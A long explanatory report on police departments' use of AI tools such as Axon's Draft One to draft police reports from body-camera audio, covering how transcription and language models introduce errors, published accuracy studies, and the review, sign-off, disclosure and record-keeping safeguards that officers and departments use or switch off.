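# AI-Drafted Police Reports and the Limits of Officer Sign-Off

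## Police reports and the arrival of AI drafting

A police report is an officer's written account of an arrest, a reported crime, a car crash or another encounter that the department has to record. It includes a form for names, times and places, and a free-text narrative in which the officer describes what happened. Since 2024, a growing number of departments, most of them in the United States, have used a large language model, the kind of AI system that runs ChatGPT, to draft the narrative from the officer's body-camera audio. The officer who was at the scene reads the draft, makes any necessary changes and signs the report. Vendors, police chiefs and some state laws treat that signature as the main safeguard against AI errors.

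### Who reads a police report

The officer writes the report soon after the incident, and a supervisor normally approves it before it enters the department's records. Prosecutors rely partly on it to decide whether to charge someone, judges use it when they set bail, and defendants plan their defence around it, according to KQED's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing The Reports Police Write*, a joint investigation with the Guardian from autumn 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* also lists insurers who assess liability, investigators who look into police misconduct, and officials who compile crime statistics among the report's users. A case may come to court months or years later, and the officer who testifies typically relies on the report for details, so an uncorrected mistake can be repeated in testimony.

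The Federation's memo describes the report as "generally the only written record" of such an encounter. Andrew Ferguson, the law professor who wrote the first law review article on AI-assisted police reports, told Murphy and O'Brien (2024) for the Associated Press investigation *Cops are using AI to write reports* that the report is sometimes the only testimony a judge sees, especially for misdemeanours. Body cameras have changed this less than one might expect, because somebody has to watch the footage, and most of it "lies untouched unless there's a civilian complaint or obvious problem", according to Axios' *Chicago company Truleo uses AI to scan police bodycam footage* (2023).

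Ferguson acknowledges that reports written by officers also have flaws, and considers it an open question whether they or AI-drafted reports are more reliable.

### Draft One and its competitors

Axon, of Scottsdale, Arizona, brought AI drafting into ordinary police work. It started in 1993 as a maker of Taser electroshock weapons and later added body cameras and online storage for their recordings. By 2024 it was the dominant supplier of body cameras in the United States. On 23 April 2024 it launched its drafting tool, Draft One, at its annual conference for police customers. According to Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024), the camera uploads its audio over the mobile network, software transcribes it, and a draft is available within five minutes of the incident's end. The language model came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Axon had also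 experimented with software that summarised video as well as audio, but its chief executive, Rick Smith, told Murphy and O'Brien that some of the results were insensitive, and the company launched with audio alone.

Axon's hold on body cameras explains much of how AI drafting reached police departments. In his letter to shareholders in Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Smith conceded that "everyone has access to frontier models" and said the company's advantage was the devices officers already wear. A department with Axon cameras already has its recordings in Axon's system and can add Draft One without buying hardware. KQED found that East Palo Alto, a California city with a budget for 36 officers, paid about $70 per camera per month, or roughly $40,000 a year.

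Truleo, the best-known early rival, first sold software that analysed body camera footage to see whether officers behaved professionally. It then added a report-writing product, Field Notes, which runs on Amazon's cloud service, according to the US Department of Justice. One version of Truleo's tool lets the officer leave a voicemail, which the software turns into a report. An officer who dictates has to recall the incident before seeing any text, but with a tool that works straight from body camera footage, as the Federation's memo points out, the officer has no chance to record a personal impression before the AI's wording influences it.

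Both new and established companies sell competitors to Draft One. Code Four, which two students left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to run, drafts narratives, warrants and affidavits, and also searches evidence files for detectives. Mark43, an established supplier of software to public safety agencies, sells ReportAI, which draws on dispatch records as well as body camera footage. Draft One was still the most prominent of these products in August 2026, when *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Stanley, 2026) renewed the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU's) objections to all of them.

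Some officers used AI to write reports before their departments bought any tools for it. The Federation recounts that a US immigration agent used ChatGPT to produce reports, and that the judge who learned of it remarked that this "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". In Seattle the police watchdog, Seattle OPA (2025), examined an allegation that a sworn employee had drafted emails and internal reports with AI, and found that the police department's policy on computers and software gave no guidance on AI. The same letter cites police chiefs who had worried in 2024 that their officers were already using AI to write reports and statements of probable cause. George Cheng, the chief executive of Code Four, which sells an alternative, said in StateScoop's *Police AI platform uses ‘Easter eggs’ to verify human review*, "Whether you like it or not, your officers are probably using ChatGPT."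 The Seattle case suggests that a department without a policy may learn of such use only when somebody complains.

British police have moved more slowly. Hertfordshire Constabulary tried a tool named ADA, which drafts witness statements rather than police reports, using the audio of video calls between officers and victims of domestic abuse. The draft takes two or three minutes. An officer checks it, officer and witness agree on a final version, and the witness signs. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, found that the grammar was sound but the storytelling was poor. The statements contained small omissions and errors, including some the software had invented. They also used words that witnesses do not normally use, a defect in a document meant to be in the witness's own voice. ADA helped people who struggled to write statements,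 but experienced officers still wrote better ones, and extra quality checks offset part of the productivity gain. The evaluation covered only the first version of the tool, and a revised version was ready for trial when the evaluation was published.

Essex and Kent have since become the largest British testers of Draft One. According to minutes of the Data Ethics Committee (2026) in Essex, 82 testers had worked with 560 AI-generated reports by June 2026, none of which belonged to a live investigation.

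### How far it has spread

The United States has no official count of agencies that draft reports with AI, and in its memo the Federation asks the Justice Department to start tracking them. Axon declined to give a figure for Draft One in 2024. In its latest annual report, the company says that more than 500 agencies use Axon Assistant, but that tool also translates conversations and answers questions about department policy through the body camera, so the figure doesn't show how many use Draft One. Bookings for the AI Era Plan, a subscription bundle that includes report drafting, are a better clue. They came to about $750 million in 2025, a tenth of the company's total. Covering Companies (2025) reported that Axon's president called the plan the fastest-growing software product in the company's history.

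The rivals have said more about how many agencies use their products. Code Four says it has nearly 140 agencies as customers. Mark43 told Stateline that "dozens" were using, testing or evaluating its AI features, which could include agencies that have only seen a demonstration (*Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, 2026). These numbers are small compared with the country's more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, but about three quarters of those agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and one large customer can produce many reports. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida generated more than 3,000 with Draft One between December 2024 and March 2025, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained and StateScoop reported.

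The National Policing Institute (2026) reports that 83% of the agencies at its April 2026 roundtable had formally deployed at least one AI tool. That figure covers AI of any kind, not just report drafting, and only includes agencies interested enough to attend. More telling, 44% of those agencies had given no AI training to anyone.

Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol* reports that the Colorado town of Frederick adopted Draft One in May 2024, and that Aurora, Boulder, Colorado Springs and several other cities followed. Denver considered it but held off. Anchorage, Alaska, dropped it after a ninety-day trial. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) reports that "a small but growing number" of departments in the state had turned to AI for reports by September 2026. Milwaukee has written rules for generative AI but has not yet used any, according to *Milwaukee Police Department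 considers use of generative AI* (Blake, 2026).

Departments also differ over which incidents officers may use the software for. Axon limited Draft One by default to minor incidents, excluding arrests and felonies, but let each agency change the setting. Oklahoma City kept to minor incidents after local prosecutors advised caution. "So no arrests, no felonies, no violent crimes," a captain there told Murphy and O'Brien. In Lafayette, Indiana, the chief let every officer use it on any kind of case from the pilot onwards. Fort Collins, Colorado, also allowed any type of report, though its officers found that the tool worked poorly in the noise of the downtown bar district.

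The Federation sensibly recommends starting small, using AI for traffic incidents before felony arrests. But a rule that excluded only felonies would still let AI draft reports on misdemeanour arrests, where, according to Ferguson, a judge may have only the report to go on. Oklahoma City avoids that problem by banning AI drafting for any incident with an arrest. Lafayette and Fort Collins rely entirely on the officer's review.

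### The vendor's case, and the signature it rests on

Police chiefs have practical reasons to want this software. About 75% of officers in a survey cited by Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) said understaffing had delayed their backup in emergencies. East Palo Alto was eight officers short of its full strength of 36 when it adopted Draft One. Paperwork also takes up much of officers' time. In another survey, cited by the Federation, 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports and 14% spent more than four. Axon says paperwork takes up to 40% of the working week, which is a maximum, not an average. A researcher who lectures to police executives at the FBI National Academy recalled in RTI's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that their puzzled questions about the technology quickly gave way to excitement.

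A police department may use AI drafting even when it has no staff shortage. The department in Portage, Michigan, is fully staffed for the first time in twenty years and uses Draft One so that its officers can spend more time in the community, its assistant chief said in Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). Whether drafting saves the promised time is disputed, and careful checking by officers reduces any time saved.

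A second argument for AI drafting is that it can capture details an officer forgets. Matt Gilmore, a police sergeant in Oklahoma City, spent nearly an hour with his dog searching for a group of suspects. Draft One wrote the report in eight seconds and included another officer's mention of the colour of the car the suspects had run from, which Gilmore did not remember hearing. An investigator would want that detail, and a tired officer typing from memory would have left it out.

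The third argument, a response to concerns about machine errors, is that the officer stays responsible for the report. Draft One requires a sign-off, which is the officer's recorded statement that he or she has reviewed the draft and that it is accurate. Smith said that prosecutors "never want to get an officer on the stand" who blames the AI for the report, and departments have adopted the same position. A Boulder spokesperson told Westword that every report remains "100 percent the responsibility" of the officer who authors it. A captain in Campbell, California, said that if an error got through, anyone could check the video to settle the matter.

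These last two arguments conflict, because the details that make a draft better than an officer's memory are ones he cannot check from memory. In the sign-off that KQED saw on an officer's screen in East Palo Alto, the officer declares the report "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". Gilmore did not remember the colour of the car, so he could vouch for it only by replaying the recording or trusting the software.

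Trusting the software is easier than checking it. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors or omissions automation bias, and it can affect even diligent, honest people. A reader has little reason to question a fluent paragraph that broadly matches what happened, and nothing in the draft alerts them to a fact it leaves out. The Data Ethics Committee in Essex advised the police there to develop safeguards against automation bias. The ACLU (2024) doubted that officers would carefully review every draft, saying they would do so "in an ideal world". Gilmore recalled looking at a finished draft and thinking, "I don't have anything to change." The draft may have been perfect, but a reader who had missed an error would have thought the same and signed it too.

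An officer's signature counts as oversight only if the officer knows enough to notice errors in the draft and then corrects them. The police in Arvada, near Denver, gave a Westword reporter a demonstration of review under favourable conditions. An intern called in a fictitious car theft and spelled out her invented surname, Martines. Draft One wrote "Martinez" and turned the vape pen she had left in the car into a "bank pen". The officer caught both mistakes, but he had finished the seven-and-a-half-minute conversation only minutes earlier, and a journalist was watching him read. Gilmore's search lasted nearly an hour, with other officers talking over the radio. If the software had got the colour of the car wrong, Gilmore would have needed a reason to doubt that sentence before he checked it against the recording.

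## How a recording becomes a draft, and where errors enter

Draft One put the colour of a car into Matt Gilmore's report after a body camera picked up another officer's remark, speech recognition software transcribed it correctly, and a language model included the detail in its summary. An error at any of these steps carries over into the next, and a language model that works from text cannot check the transcript against the audio. Anthony Berghammer, a data scientist at RTI, therefore advises departments to understand each component.

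Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Axon, describe the company's process in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (ASR is automatic speech recognition). The first draft is the language model's output before the officer changes anything. Axon designed the system so that the company can swap in a better speech recogniser or language model. A department that tested the tool carefully one year may therefore be using different models the next, with different errors.

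### From the microphone to the transcript

The camera sits on the officer's body, so it picks up that officer's voice best and a passenger on the far side of a car less clearly. Kulkarni and colleagues list vehicle noise, other people's conversations and radio chatter among the sounds that spoil a transcript. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) advises officers in noisy places to repeat back what people tell them. The software labels recordings with poor sound "not recommended" for drafting.

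The recording may come from another officer's camera. By default, officers can draft only from recordings assigned to them, but a department can let them use any file they have permission to open. The software writes in the first person unless the department chooses otherwise, so an officer may be editing an "I" narrative based on a colleague's recording.

Speech recognition turns the sound into words with time stamps. Engineers measure its accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate gives every word the same weight, so missing the "not" in "I did not touch her" counts the same as missing an "um".

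Accents and slang make it harder to turn a recording into an accurate draft. David Ferguson, who runs Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers (not the law professor Andrew Ferguson), raised both problems in The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025). Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, told RTI that a resident reporting something suspicious speaks very differently from a gang member who uses slang. Axon says its own studies found no statistically significant difference between races in how complete, consistent or severely worded Draft One's output was. The Park Record could not find the more detailed report on those studies that Axon promised in April 2024.

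Translation adds another step when a witness speaks a language other than English. The Park Record reported that Draft One could handle Spanish, but in its May 2026 guide Axon lists English as the only supported language and asks officers who can translate to do so aloud. The draft then contains the officer's translation of what the witness said. A mistranslation reads just as well as a correct translation, so someone who knows the language has to listen to the witness on the recording to find it.

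*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) explains that some speech recognition tools also pass the transcript through a language model that corrects spelling, grammar and speaker labels. The model can replace a garbled phrase, which would have warned a reader that speech recognition had failed, with a fluent wrong guess that looks like any other sentence.

### Deciding who spoke

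A transcript also needs speaker attribution, a record of who said what. The software has to separate the voices and label each one consistently. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, when several people speak, and especially when they speak at once, the software can attribute part of one person's speech to another.

In police work, attributing a sentence to the wrong speaker can do more harm than mishearing a word. If the suspect says "He hit me first" and the transcript labels the victim as the speaker, a defence reads as an accusation, even though every word is correct.

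### The model and its hidden instructions

The language model receives the transcript and a prompt, a set of instructions that the vendor wrote. Berghammer calls these background prompts part of each vendor's "secret sauce". They may be as simple as a statement that the model is an expert in policing. Axon's prompt contains detailed instructions about quality and safety, but Kulkarni and colleagues do not print it, so outsiders cannot check what Axon instructs the model to leave out or how Axon instructs it to treat doubtful passages.

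Officers enter the type of incident and the severity of the charge before they generate a draft. The 2025 system did not use those answers to write the narrative. Axon's engineers explained that they wanted the draft to reflect the transcript and not draw conclusions about the suspect. For departments that also use Axon's records software, however, the 2026 guide says that Draft One includes whatever the officer has already typed into the rest of the report, and it recommends filling in every field first. A wrong name in the form could then be repeated in the narrative, and the match would make the name seem correct.

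The model writes the narrative one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates how probable each option is, given the instructions, the transcript and the text so far, and picks one of the likely ones. A good model usually stays close to the transcript, because the transcript strongly affects those probabilities. But the model has also learned how police reports usually go, so after "I asked the driver to step out of the vehicle", the sentence "The driver complied" is a likely continuation even if nobody on the recording said anything about it.

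Turning speech into a report can also turn a record of what an officer said into a claim about what happened. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) asked what the software would do if an officer said, "the suspect has a gun". The draft could state that the officer said this, that the suspect was armed, or that the officer saw him produce a weapon. The transcript supports only the first. "Stop resisting" raises the same problem, because an officer can shout it at someone who is lying still.

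Draft One offers drafts of about 200 words, 300 to 500 words, or 600 to 800 words, while half an hour of conversation can run to several thousand. The model has to leave out most of a conversation that long, possibly including a suspect's denial, and the draft doesn't show where material was omitted.

Where the transcript lacks something that a report needs, the model can leave a placeholder, a bracketed prompt such as [INSERT ...] that the officer must fill in or delete. Kulkarni and colleagues intended placeholders for actions and observations that the microphone missed. EFF objects that an officer can quickly delete them. A more basic limit is that the model can insert a placeholder only where it detects a gap. When the recogniser puts a wrong word in the transcript, there is no gap to detect, and the model uses that word in the draft.

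### Dictation and video

Draft One no longer relies on the recording alone. In 2025 Axon added post-incident narration, which lets an officer speak or type further details for the model to work into the draft. If the department allows it, the officer can generate a narrative from dictation alone. Axon (2025) said it made the change because key details "can often be visual" or come out only after the call. The company then added questions, based on the transcript, about what the officer did and why, and what the audio missed. According to Axon (2026), these were due to reach all customers by the end of May 2026.

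Draft One still does not analyse video images. Axon's guide says it processes transcripts, narration and typed details, and Axon warns there that the draft cannot include what nobody said aloud. Code Four uses video as well as audio, according to The Park Record, and FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* adds that it can track tone and sentiment. Video may capture details that an audio tool would miss, such as a hand in a pocket, but it also gives the software more to misinterpret. David Ferguson worries about how it will read facial expressions and body language, particularly those of people from minorities.

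Dictation is a good way to fill in what silence on the recording leaves out, but it makes the source of a sentence harder to trace. A constable in Fredericton, Canada, told Axon that he uses it to add what other officers saw, heard or did. Axon logs that an officer supplied dictation or typed notes but does not store them. If a detail in the draft is missing from the recording, the officer could have remembered it, a colleague could have supplied it, or the model could have invented it. A lawyer who opens the file a year later may be unable to tell which.

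### Which errors show on the page

Anyone who reads the draft can spot some errors, but only someone who was there or who plays the recording can spot others. The "bank pen" in the table below comes from the Arvada demonstration. The other examples, except the film, are invented.

| Kind of error | Example | What the page shows | What it takes to be sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard words | "Vape pen" becomes "bank pen" | A problem only if the result makes no sense | Replaying a few seconds of audio |
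| Words given to the wrong speaker | A witness's threat becomes the suspect's | Usually nothing | Remembering who spoke, or replaying and telling the voices apart |
| Background sound taken as event | Film dialogue enters the incident | A problem only if the content is out of place | Remembering the television, or replaying |
| Unsupported statement | "I read him his rights", when nobody did | Nothing | A clear memory, or replaying the whole recording |
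| Inferred gesture or motive | A pause becomes "he looked away nervously" | A clue, if the reader knows that the tool has no video | Memory, or watching the video |
| Omission of what was seen but not said | A bruise that nobody mentioned | Nothing, unless a placeholder asks | Memory, or watching the video |

An unsupported statement, one that nothing in the recording bears out, takes more work to check than a misheard word. The officer can correct "bank pen" by playing one moment of the conversation, but he has to play all of it to establish that nobody read the suspect his rights. Such inventions have appeared in the Hertfordshire witness statements and in a report in King County, Washington, that mentioned an officer who was not there.

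Omissions are even harder to catch because the reader has no sentence to question. If the camera was pointing away from a bruise, the officer's memory is the only check. Quinn told RTI that what officers see is often worth more than what people say, especially when somebody is lying. But memory is limited too. Josh Weishar, a police sergeant in Heber City, Utah, found Draft One's reports more detailed than his own because an officer remembers only "the key facts".

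### The officer who became a frog

The best-known error in an AI-drafted police report also comes from Heber City. In December 2025 FOX 13 News reported that an AI system had described an officer there as turning into a frog. The Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, and its dialogue went into the report. "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports," Sergeant Rick Keel said. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) brought the story to national readers.

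The details are less certain than the retellings suggest. The Park Record reported that the city's police chief, Parker Sever, told the council a very similar story in late October, before his department began its own trial. In his version, the report came from West Jordan, another Utah department, where his son-in-law works. The film was a Harry Potter movie, and a magic book appeared and granted wishes. There may have been two such reports, or one whose details changed as people retold the story. FOX 13 News does not say which product wrote the report in its story.

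Both versions have the same plausible cause. Axon describes Draft One as summarising all of the dialogue in the transcript, and a line from a television looks the same there as a line from a witness. Because the words were on the recording, an instruction to use only the transcript would not have kept the frog out of the report.

Absurd errors like this are the least dangerous, because even a supervisor or prosecutor who was never at the scene would notice them. Sever recalled that until he reached the sentence about the frog, he had been thinking, "this really looks like an officer wrote it". If the television had been showing a crime drama, and a character had said "I'll kill you if you call them", the line would have fitted easily into a report on a domestic dispute, even though nobody in the house had made the threat.

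AI drafts can contain errors even when the incident is routine. When Heber City staged a traffic stop for FOX 13 News and ran the footage through Code Four, the draft contained nothing fantastical but still needed corrections. KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) reports that the department has continued to use AI drafting, with officers reviewing the results.

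### A traffic stop, from recording to charge

An invented example shows how a small error can pass through every step. An officer stops a car at night because of a broken tail light. Two men are inside. The officer sees a pouch between the seats and asks whose it is. The passenger says "that's mine" just as the driver says "I'm just giving him a lift".

The recording is accurate, and a person who listens to it twice can hear two voices. The speech recogniser transcribes every word correctly but attributes the overlapping remarks to one man, and matches him to the voice that gave the driver's name a minute earlier. The transcript therefore has the driver making both remarks, as "That's mine, I'm just giving him a lift."

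The model then writes, "I asked who owned the pouch. The driver stated that it was his and that he was giving the passenger a lift." This summary is faithful to the transcript, reads well, and leaves no gap for a placeholder. An officer who doubts it and checks the transcript will find the same mistake there, and may take that as confirmation. To catch the error, he has to remember which man claimed the pouch or listen to the recording again.

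The pouch turns out to contain illegal pills. Ownership is now the central question, and the prosecutor has a report that says the driver admitted the pouch was his and omits the passenger's admission. If the officer signs the report and rereads it before he testifies, he may come to remember the stop that way. David Ferguson warned of this effect, likening it to how people who compare notes absorb each other's observations.

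Calder and colleagues study how such errors affect case progression, the path of a case through the justice system. An error can make a case go ahead when it should stop, or the reverse. In the traffic stop it does both, since the driver faces a charge and the passenger may not. Calder and colleagues give the example of a language model that adds content to a witness statement. If the case is weak, the addition may lead to a charge that the real evidence would not justify. The defence in a strong case may discover the addition and use it to discredit a truthful witness. They describe 17 risks across 15 policing tasks, with 42 examples of the possible effects in England and Wales. These examples are reasoned scenarios and don't show how common the errors are.

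### How often the errors occur

The best available figures come from research systems. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested AI pipelines on UKBWV-27, a set of 27 publicly released body camera recordings from 16 British police forces. The recordings total 118 minutes, excluding studio segments and other news material. Mustafa and Husain describe the set as a pilot stress test, not a representative sample. News outlets published 24 of the recordings, which lean towards serious, high-profile incidents and include few routine encounters. The models' training data may also have included some of the footage or news coverage of it.

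Each pipeline received video and sound, and produced a timed list of events and a transcript labelled by speaker. None was a police report-writing product or wrote a narrative. The researchers' own pipeline, which police have not used, had one model for the images, another for the sound, and OpenAI's GPT-5 to combine the results. A separate AI model then judged whether the recording supported each reported event.

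| Pipeline | Word error rate | Utterances misattributed | Reported events unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' hybrid | 5.7% | 27.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 30.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 12.5% | 36.2% | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 13.7% | 47.6% | 29.5% |

The gap between the first two columns matters most for police reports. The best pipeline got about 94% of the words right but attributed more than a quarter of the utterances to the wrong speaker. A reader who judges such a transcript by its wording will therefore trust it too much about who said what.

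The misattribution figure includes utterances that a pipeline missed altogether, so it is higher than a count of mix-ups alone would be. But it can also miss some mix-ups, because the researchers scored only whether the speaker was an officer, a member of the public or somebody else. In the invented traffic stop, the driver and passenger are both members of the public, so the benchmark would have counted the error as correct.

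Not all of the unsupported events, which made up 13.6% of the total (about one in seven), were invented. The researchers also counted an event as unsupported if it was partly wrong, if it duplicated another event, or if the footage was too unclear to decide. A true event can also lack support because it happened out of the camera's view. The AI judge agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 sample events. It accepted one of the 25 events that the humans had classed as unsupported, but in so small a sample, its true rate of such mistakes could be nearly one in five.

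Mustafa and Husain told the three general-purpose models, "Do not invent events to make the narrative complete", and instructed them to report uncertainty instead of guessing. Between 14.2% and 29.5% of each model's events were still unsupported. A vendor's hidden prompt may be better, but a department should not accept a prompt as proof that the output is accurate.

Results were worse on longer and noisier recordings. The researchers scored event detection from 0 to 100, combining how many of the real events a pipeline found with how many of its reported events were correct. Their own pipeline scored 68.3 on recordings of under two minutes and 53.0 on those of more than five. It scored 49.7 on the three recordings with mostly shouting or crowd noise. Three recordings are very few, but all four pipelines did worst on them, and police often have to write reports about noisy scenes. Mustafa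 and Husain say such errors could do harm at protests. They think the worst errors for an individual suspect are inventing an act of aggression and attributing somebody else's threat to the suspect.

Mustafa and Husain found no published study that had checked the output of police body camera tools against the footage in this way. Researchers had judged the tools by whether officers used them and whether they saved time. Kulkarni and colleagues did assess quality for Axon, whose system 326 police agencies were piloting at the time. In a blind comparison, 24 experts rated 113 pairs of reports, with one report in each pair written using the system and the other without it. On a five-point scale, the assisted reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Kulkarni and colleagues report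 no score for accuracy against the recording, so a report that attributed the passenger's words to the driver could have scored well in all five categories.

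## The review screen, the signature and the record of who wrote what

In the first draft of the report on the invented traffic stop, the driver claims the passenger's pouch. Draft One will not warn the officer about that sentence, but he must go through a review screen and sign a statement before he can use the whole draft. Axon's May 2026 user guide describes what he sees there and which checks his department can switch on or off.

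### From preview to signature

After the officer chooses a recording, answers a few questions about the incident and adds any details of his own, the software shows him a preview. He can ask for a longer or shorter version, add more details, discard the draft, or press Insert to put the text into an editing window. Axon's only advice on when to discard a draft is that he should do so if revising it would take longer than writing the narrative himself.

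In the editing window, the officer checks the name and date at the top, deals with the placeholders, and adds anything he saw that nobody said aloud. Axon tells him that careful review is "YOUR responsibility" and warns him not to assume the draft is complete and accurate.

If the department uses Axon's records software, the narrative is already in the report, and the officer submits it to a supervisor. If it uses another company's system, he copies the text from Axon's window and pastes it there. In both cases, he must first type his name below a statement. By default, he states that he used Draft One, reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits and believes that the report matches his recollection. The statement ends, "If needed, I am willing to testify to the accuracy of this report." Departments can replace the statement with their own.

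Axon's log records this step as signing for a "liability disclosure", which is a fair description because the typed name identifies who takes responsibility for the text. The name does not show whether the officer read every sentence or played any of the recording.

An officer who pastes into another company's system can also take a good part of the draft without signing. Axon lets him copy highlighted passages of up to 250 characters at a time, and the statement appears only when he has taken half the draft. From a draft of 2,500 characters he could copy five passages, or roughly 200 words, as long as a whole draft in Draft One's short format. The log would then show a request for a draft but no signature, just as if he had discarded the draft and written the report himself.

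### What each safeguard checks

The City of Boulder tells residents that safeguards make sure an officer reviews and approves every report, "ensuring accuracy and ownership of the information". It also concedes on the same page that the narratives can contain mistakes. The safeguards come from Axon, and each one checks something narrower than accuracy.

The placeholders are always on. Axon's *Draft One vs Other Generative AI Solutions for Police Report Writing*, a 2024 marketing paper, opens with a sample draft about a driver who was speeding in a school zone. The draft is less than a page long and has seven placeholders, including [INSERT method of speed determination]. That prompt is useful because a driver who disputes the stop will want to know whether the officer used radar or judged the speed by eye. Axon claims in the paper that officers cannot copy a narrative until they have reviewed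 and updated every section that needs more information.

The software checks only for leftover [INSERT] statements and rejects a report that contains one. When the officer clicks inside the brackets, the software selects the whole placeholder, so he can type over it or delete it with one key. If he deletes it, the report gives speeding as the reason for the stop but omits how he knew the driver was speeding. If he types "radar", the software cannot verify that he used radar.

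A department can choose to have Draft One plant absurd sentences in the text, which appear only after the officer has pressed Insert. One of Axon's examples is about an international spy network of highly trained squirrels. The officer cannot copy or submit the narrative while such a sentence remains. The software can confirm that the officer has removed the sentence because it planted it, but it cannot confirm that the officer has removed a genuine error.

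But an officer can find the squirrels with a quick skim. Like the frog in the Utah report, they are obvious, while the sentence about the driver's pouch looks normal. An officer who misses a planted error faces no consequence except that the software stops him and he has to go back and look for it. Axon's guide lists no log entry for a failed attempt, so his department would not learn from the log that he had tried to sign a report he had barely read.

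A department can also set a minimum edit of 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words. It can have the software block submission until the officer meets the minimum, or only notify him that he has fallen short. Deleting or moving words counts toward the minimum. Removing a planted error or a placeholder does not, but typing new text in place of a placeholder does.

If an officer must change at least 10% of a 400-word draft, he could meet the requirement by moving a 40-word paragraph from the beginning to the end, or by filling in seven placeholders with six words each. But to correct the traffic stop report, he needs to change only a handful of words in one sentence. He would then have to change another thirty or so words in a report that is now correct, and could introduce a new error.

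The most useful aid is the recording. In Axon's evidence software, the transcript and video appear beside the draft, and in its records software the officer can open them from a sidebar. He could settle who claimed the pouch by playing the right few seconds, but the workflow doesn't require him to.

Some users may be unable to play the recording. When an administrator creates a new role in Axon's evidence software, the default settings let people in that role read transcripts and generate drafts, but not watch the video or hear the audio. Unless the administrator grants that permission separately, officers in that role can sign drafts but cannot check them against the recording.

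Axon also advertises a safeguard that requires nothing of the officer. It says in the marketing paper that it has turned off the language model's "creativity" so that Draft One sticks to the facts. Presumably, Axon set the model to choose the most likely wording with little or no randomness. That would make the drafts more consistent, but they could still be untrue.

Even the mandatory checks depend on software that can fail. EFF learned from public records that Axon had told police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug its engineers had found, which let officers bypass the guardrails at least three times. That is few compared with the thousands of drafts a large agency can produce, but readers can't identify the affected reports because a finished report doesn't show which checks its author passed or avoided.

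### Which settings departments choose

No public register lists the safeguards each department uses. The settings in the table come from Axon's guide, and most of what is known about departments' choices comes from records that EFF obtained.

| Safeguard | Setting | What departments have done |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Always on | No choice |
| Signed statement | Always required, with adjustable wording | Campbell, California, selected the default wording |
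| Block on arrests and felonies | On by default | Lafayette and Fort Collins allowed any case; Palm Beach County excludes incidents with a criminal charge |
| Planted errors | Optional | Axon reported a poor reception |
| Minimum edit | Optional | Unknown |
| Disclosure in the report | Optional | Palm Beach County, Lake Havasu City and Campbell require it; Lafayette does not; Frederick turned off the automatic version |
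| Keeping the first draft | Off by default, US only | California law requires it |

Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, conceded that the company was getting "not-great feedback" from agencies about planted errors, according to the ACLU. This is unsurprising, because departments buy the software to save time, and both planted errors and a minimum edit take up officers' time on every report, even those that need no correction.

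The block on arrests and felonies depends on the officer's own answers about the incident. If he says the charge is a felony and the software blocks the draft, he can go back, change his answer and try again. Axon foresaw this and logs his answers each time, so a department can catch him if someone checks the log.

Disclosure, which means telling a report's readers or the defence that AI helped write it, gives prosecutors and defence lawyers a reason to look for errors, though it catches none itself. Tekendra Parmar's investigation for Mother Jones, featured in Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025), found that many departments trying out Draft One were not disclosing its use. Andrew Ferguson writes in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that the Lafayette and Fort Collins departments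 deliberately turned off the software's transparency defaults. He adds that some chiefs did not know which reports AI had drafted, because officers pasted the text into reports they presented as their own.

Even when a department has turned on the disclosure, an officer can delete it before copying or submitting the narrative. Axon's log still shows that the officer used Draft One, but if the report is in another company's system, a reader who sees no disclosure has little reason to ask for the log.

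### The drafts that Axon did not keep

EFF published its investigation of Draft One in July 2025, after asking dozens of police agencies for records. It found that Axon kept neither the first draft nor any of the officer's edited versions. For departments with another company's records system, the text existed only in the officer's browser tab and disappeared when he closed it. If he had generated several drafts from the same recording, nobody could later check whether they differed.

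Axon deliberately chose not to keep the drafts. At a recorded roundtable, its senior product manager for generative AI said "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors. A lawyer cannot demand a draft that no longer exists. Axon presented this as an advantage on its product page, promising a log of each use "to support transparency without storing the draft itself".

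EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" while an officer is talking, just to show that he is listening. The report may then describe him as agreeing with an accusation. Without the first draft, a reader cannot tell whether the model or the officer introduced that misinterpretation. EFF also warned that an officer whose testimony contradicts his report could blame the AI, and that Draft One's design makes such a claim hard to disprove. An honest officer, too, would be unable to prove that a false sentence had come from the software.

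Another Axon employee, from the division that works with prosecutors and courts, compared Draft One to a word processor. The employee argued that officers who use AI should not have to save every version of a report, since officers who type their reports do not have to. EFF replied that a typed report comes from one person's thinking, while Draft One involves two parties. EFF therefore sees two records, the version that Axon's software generates and the version that the officer edits.

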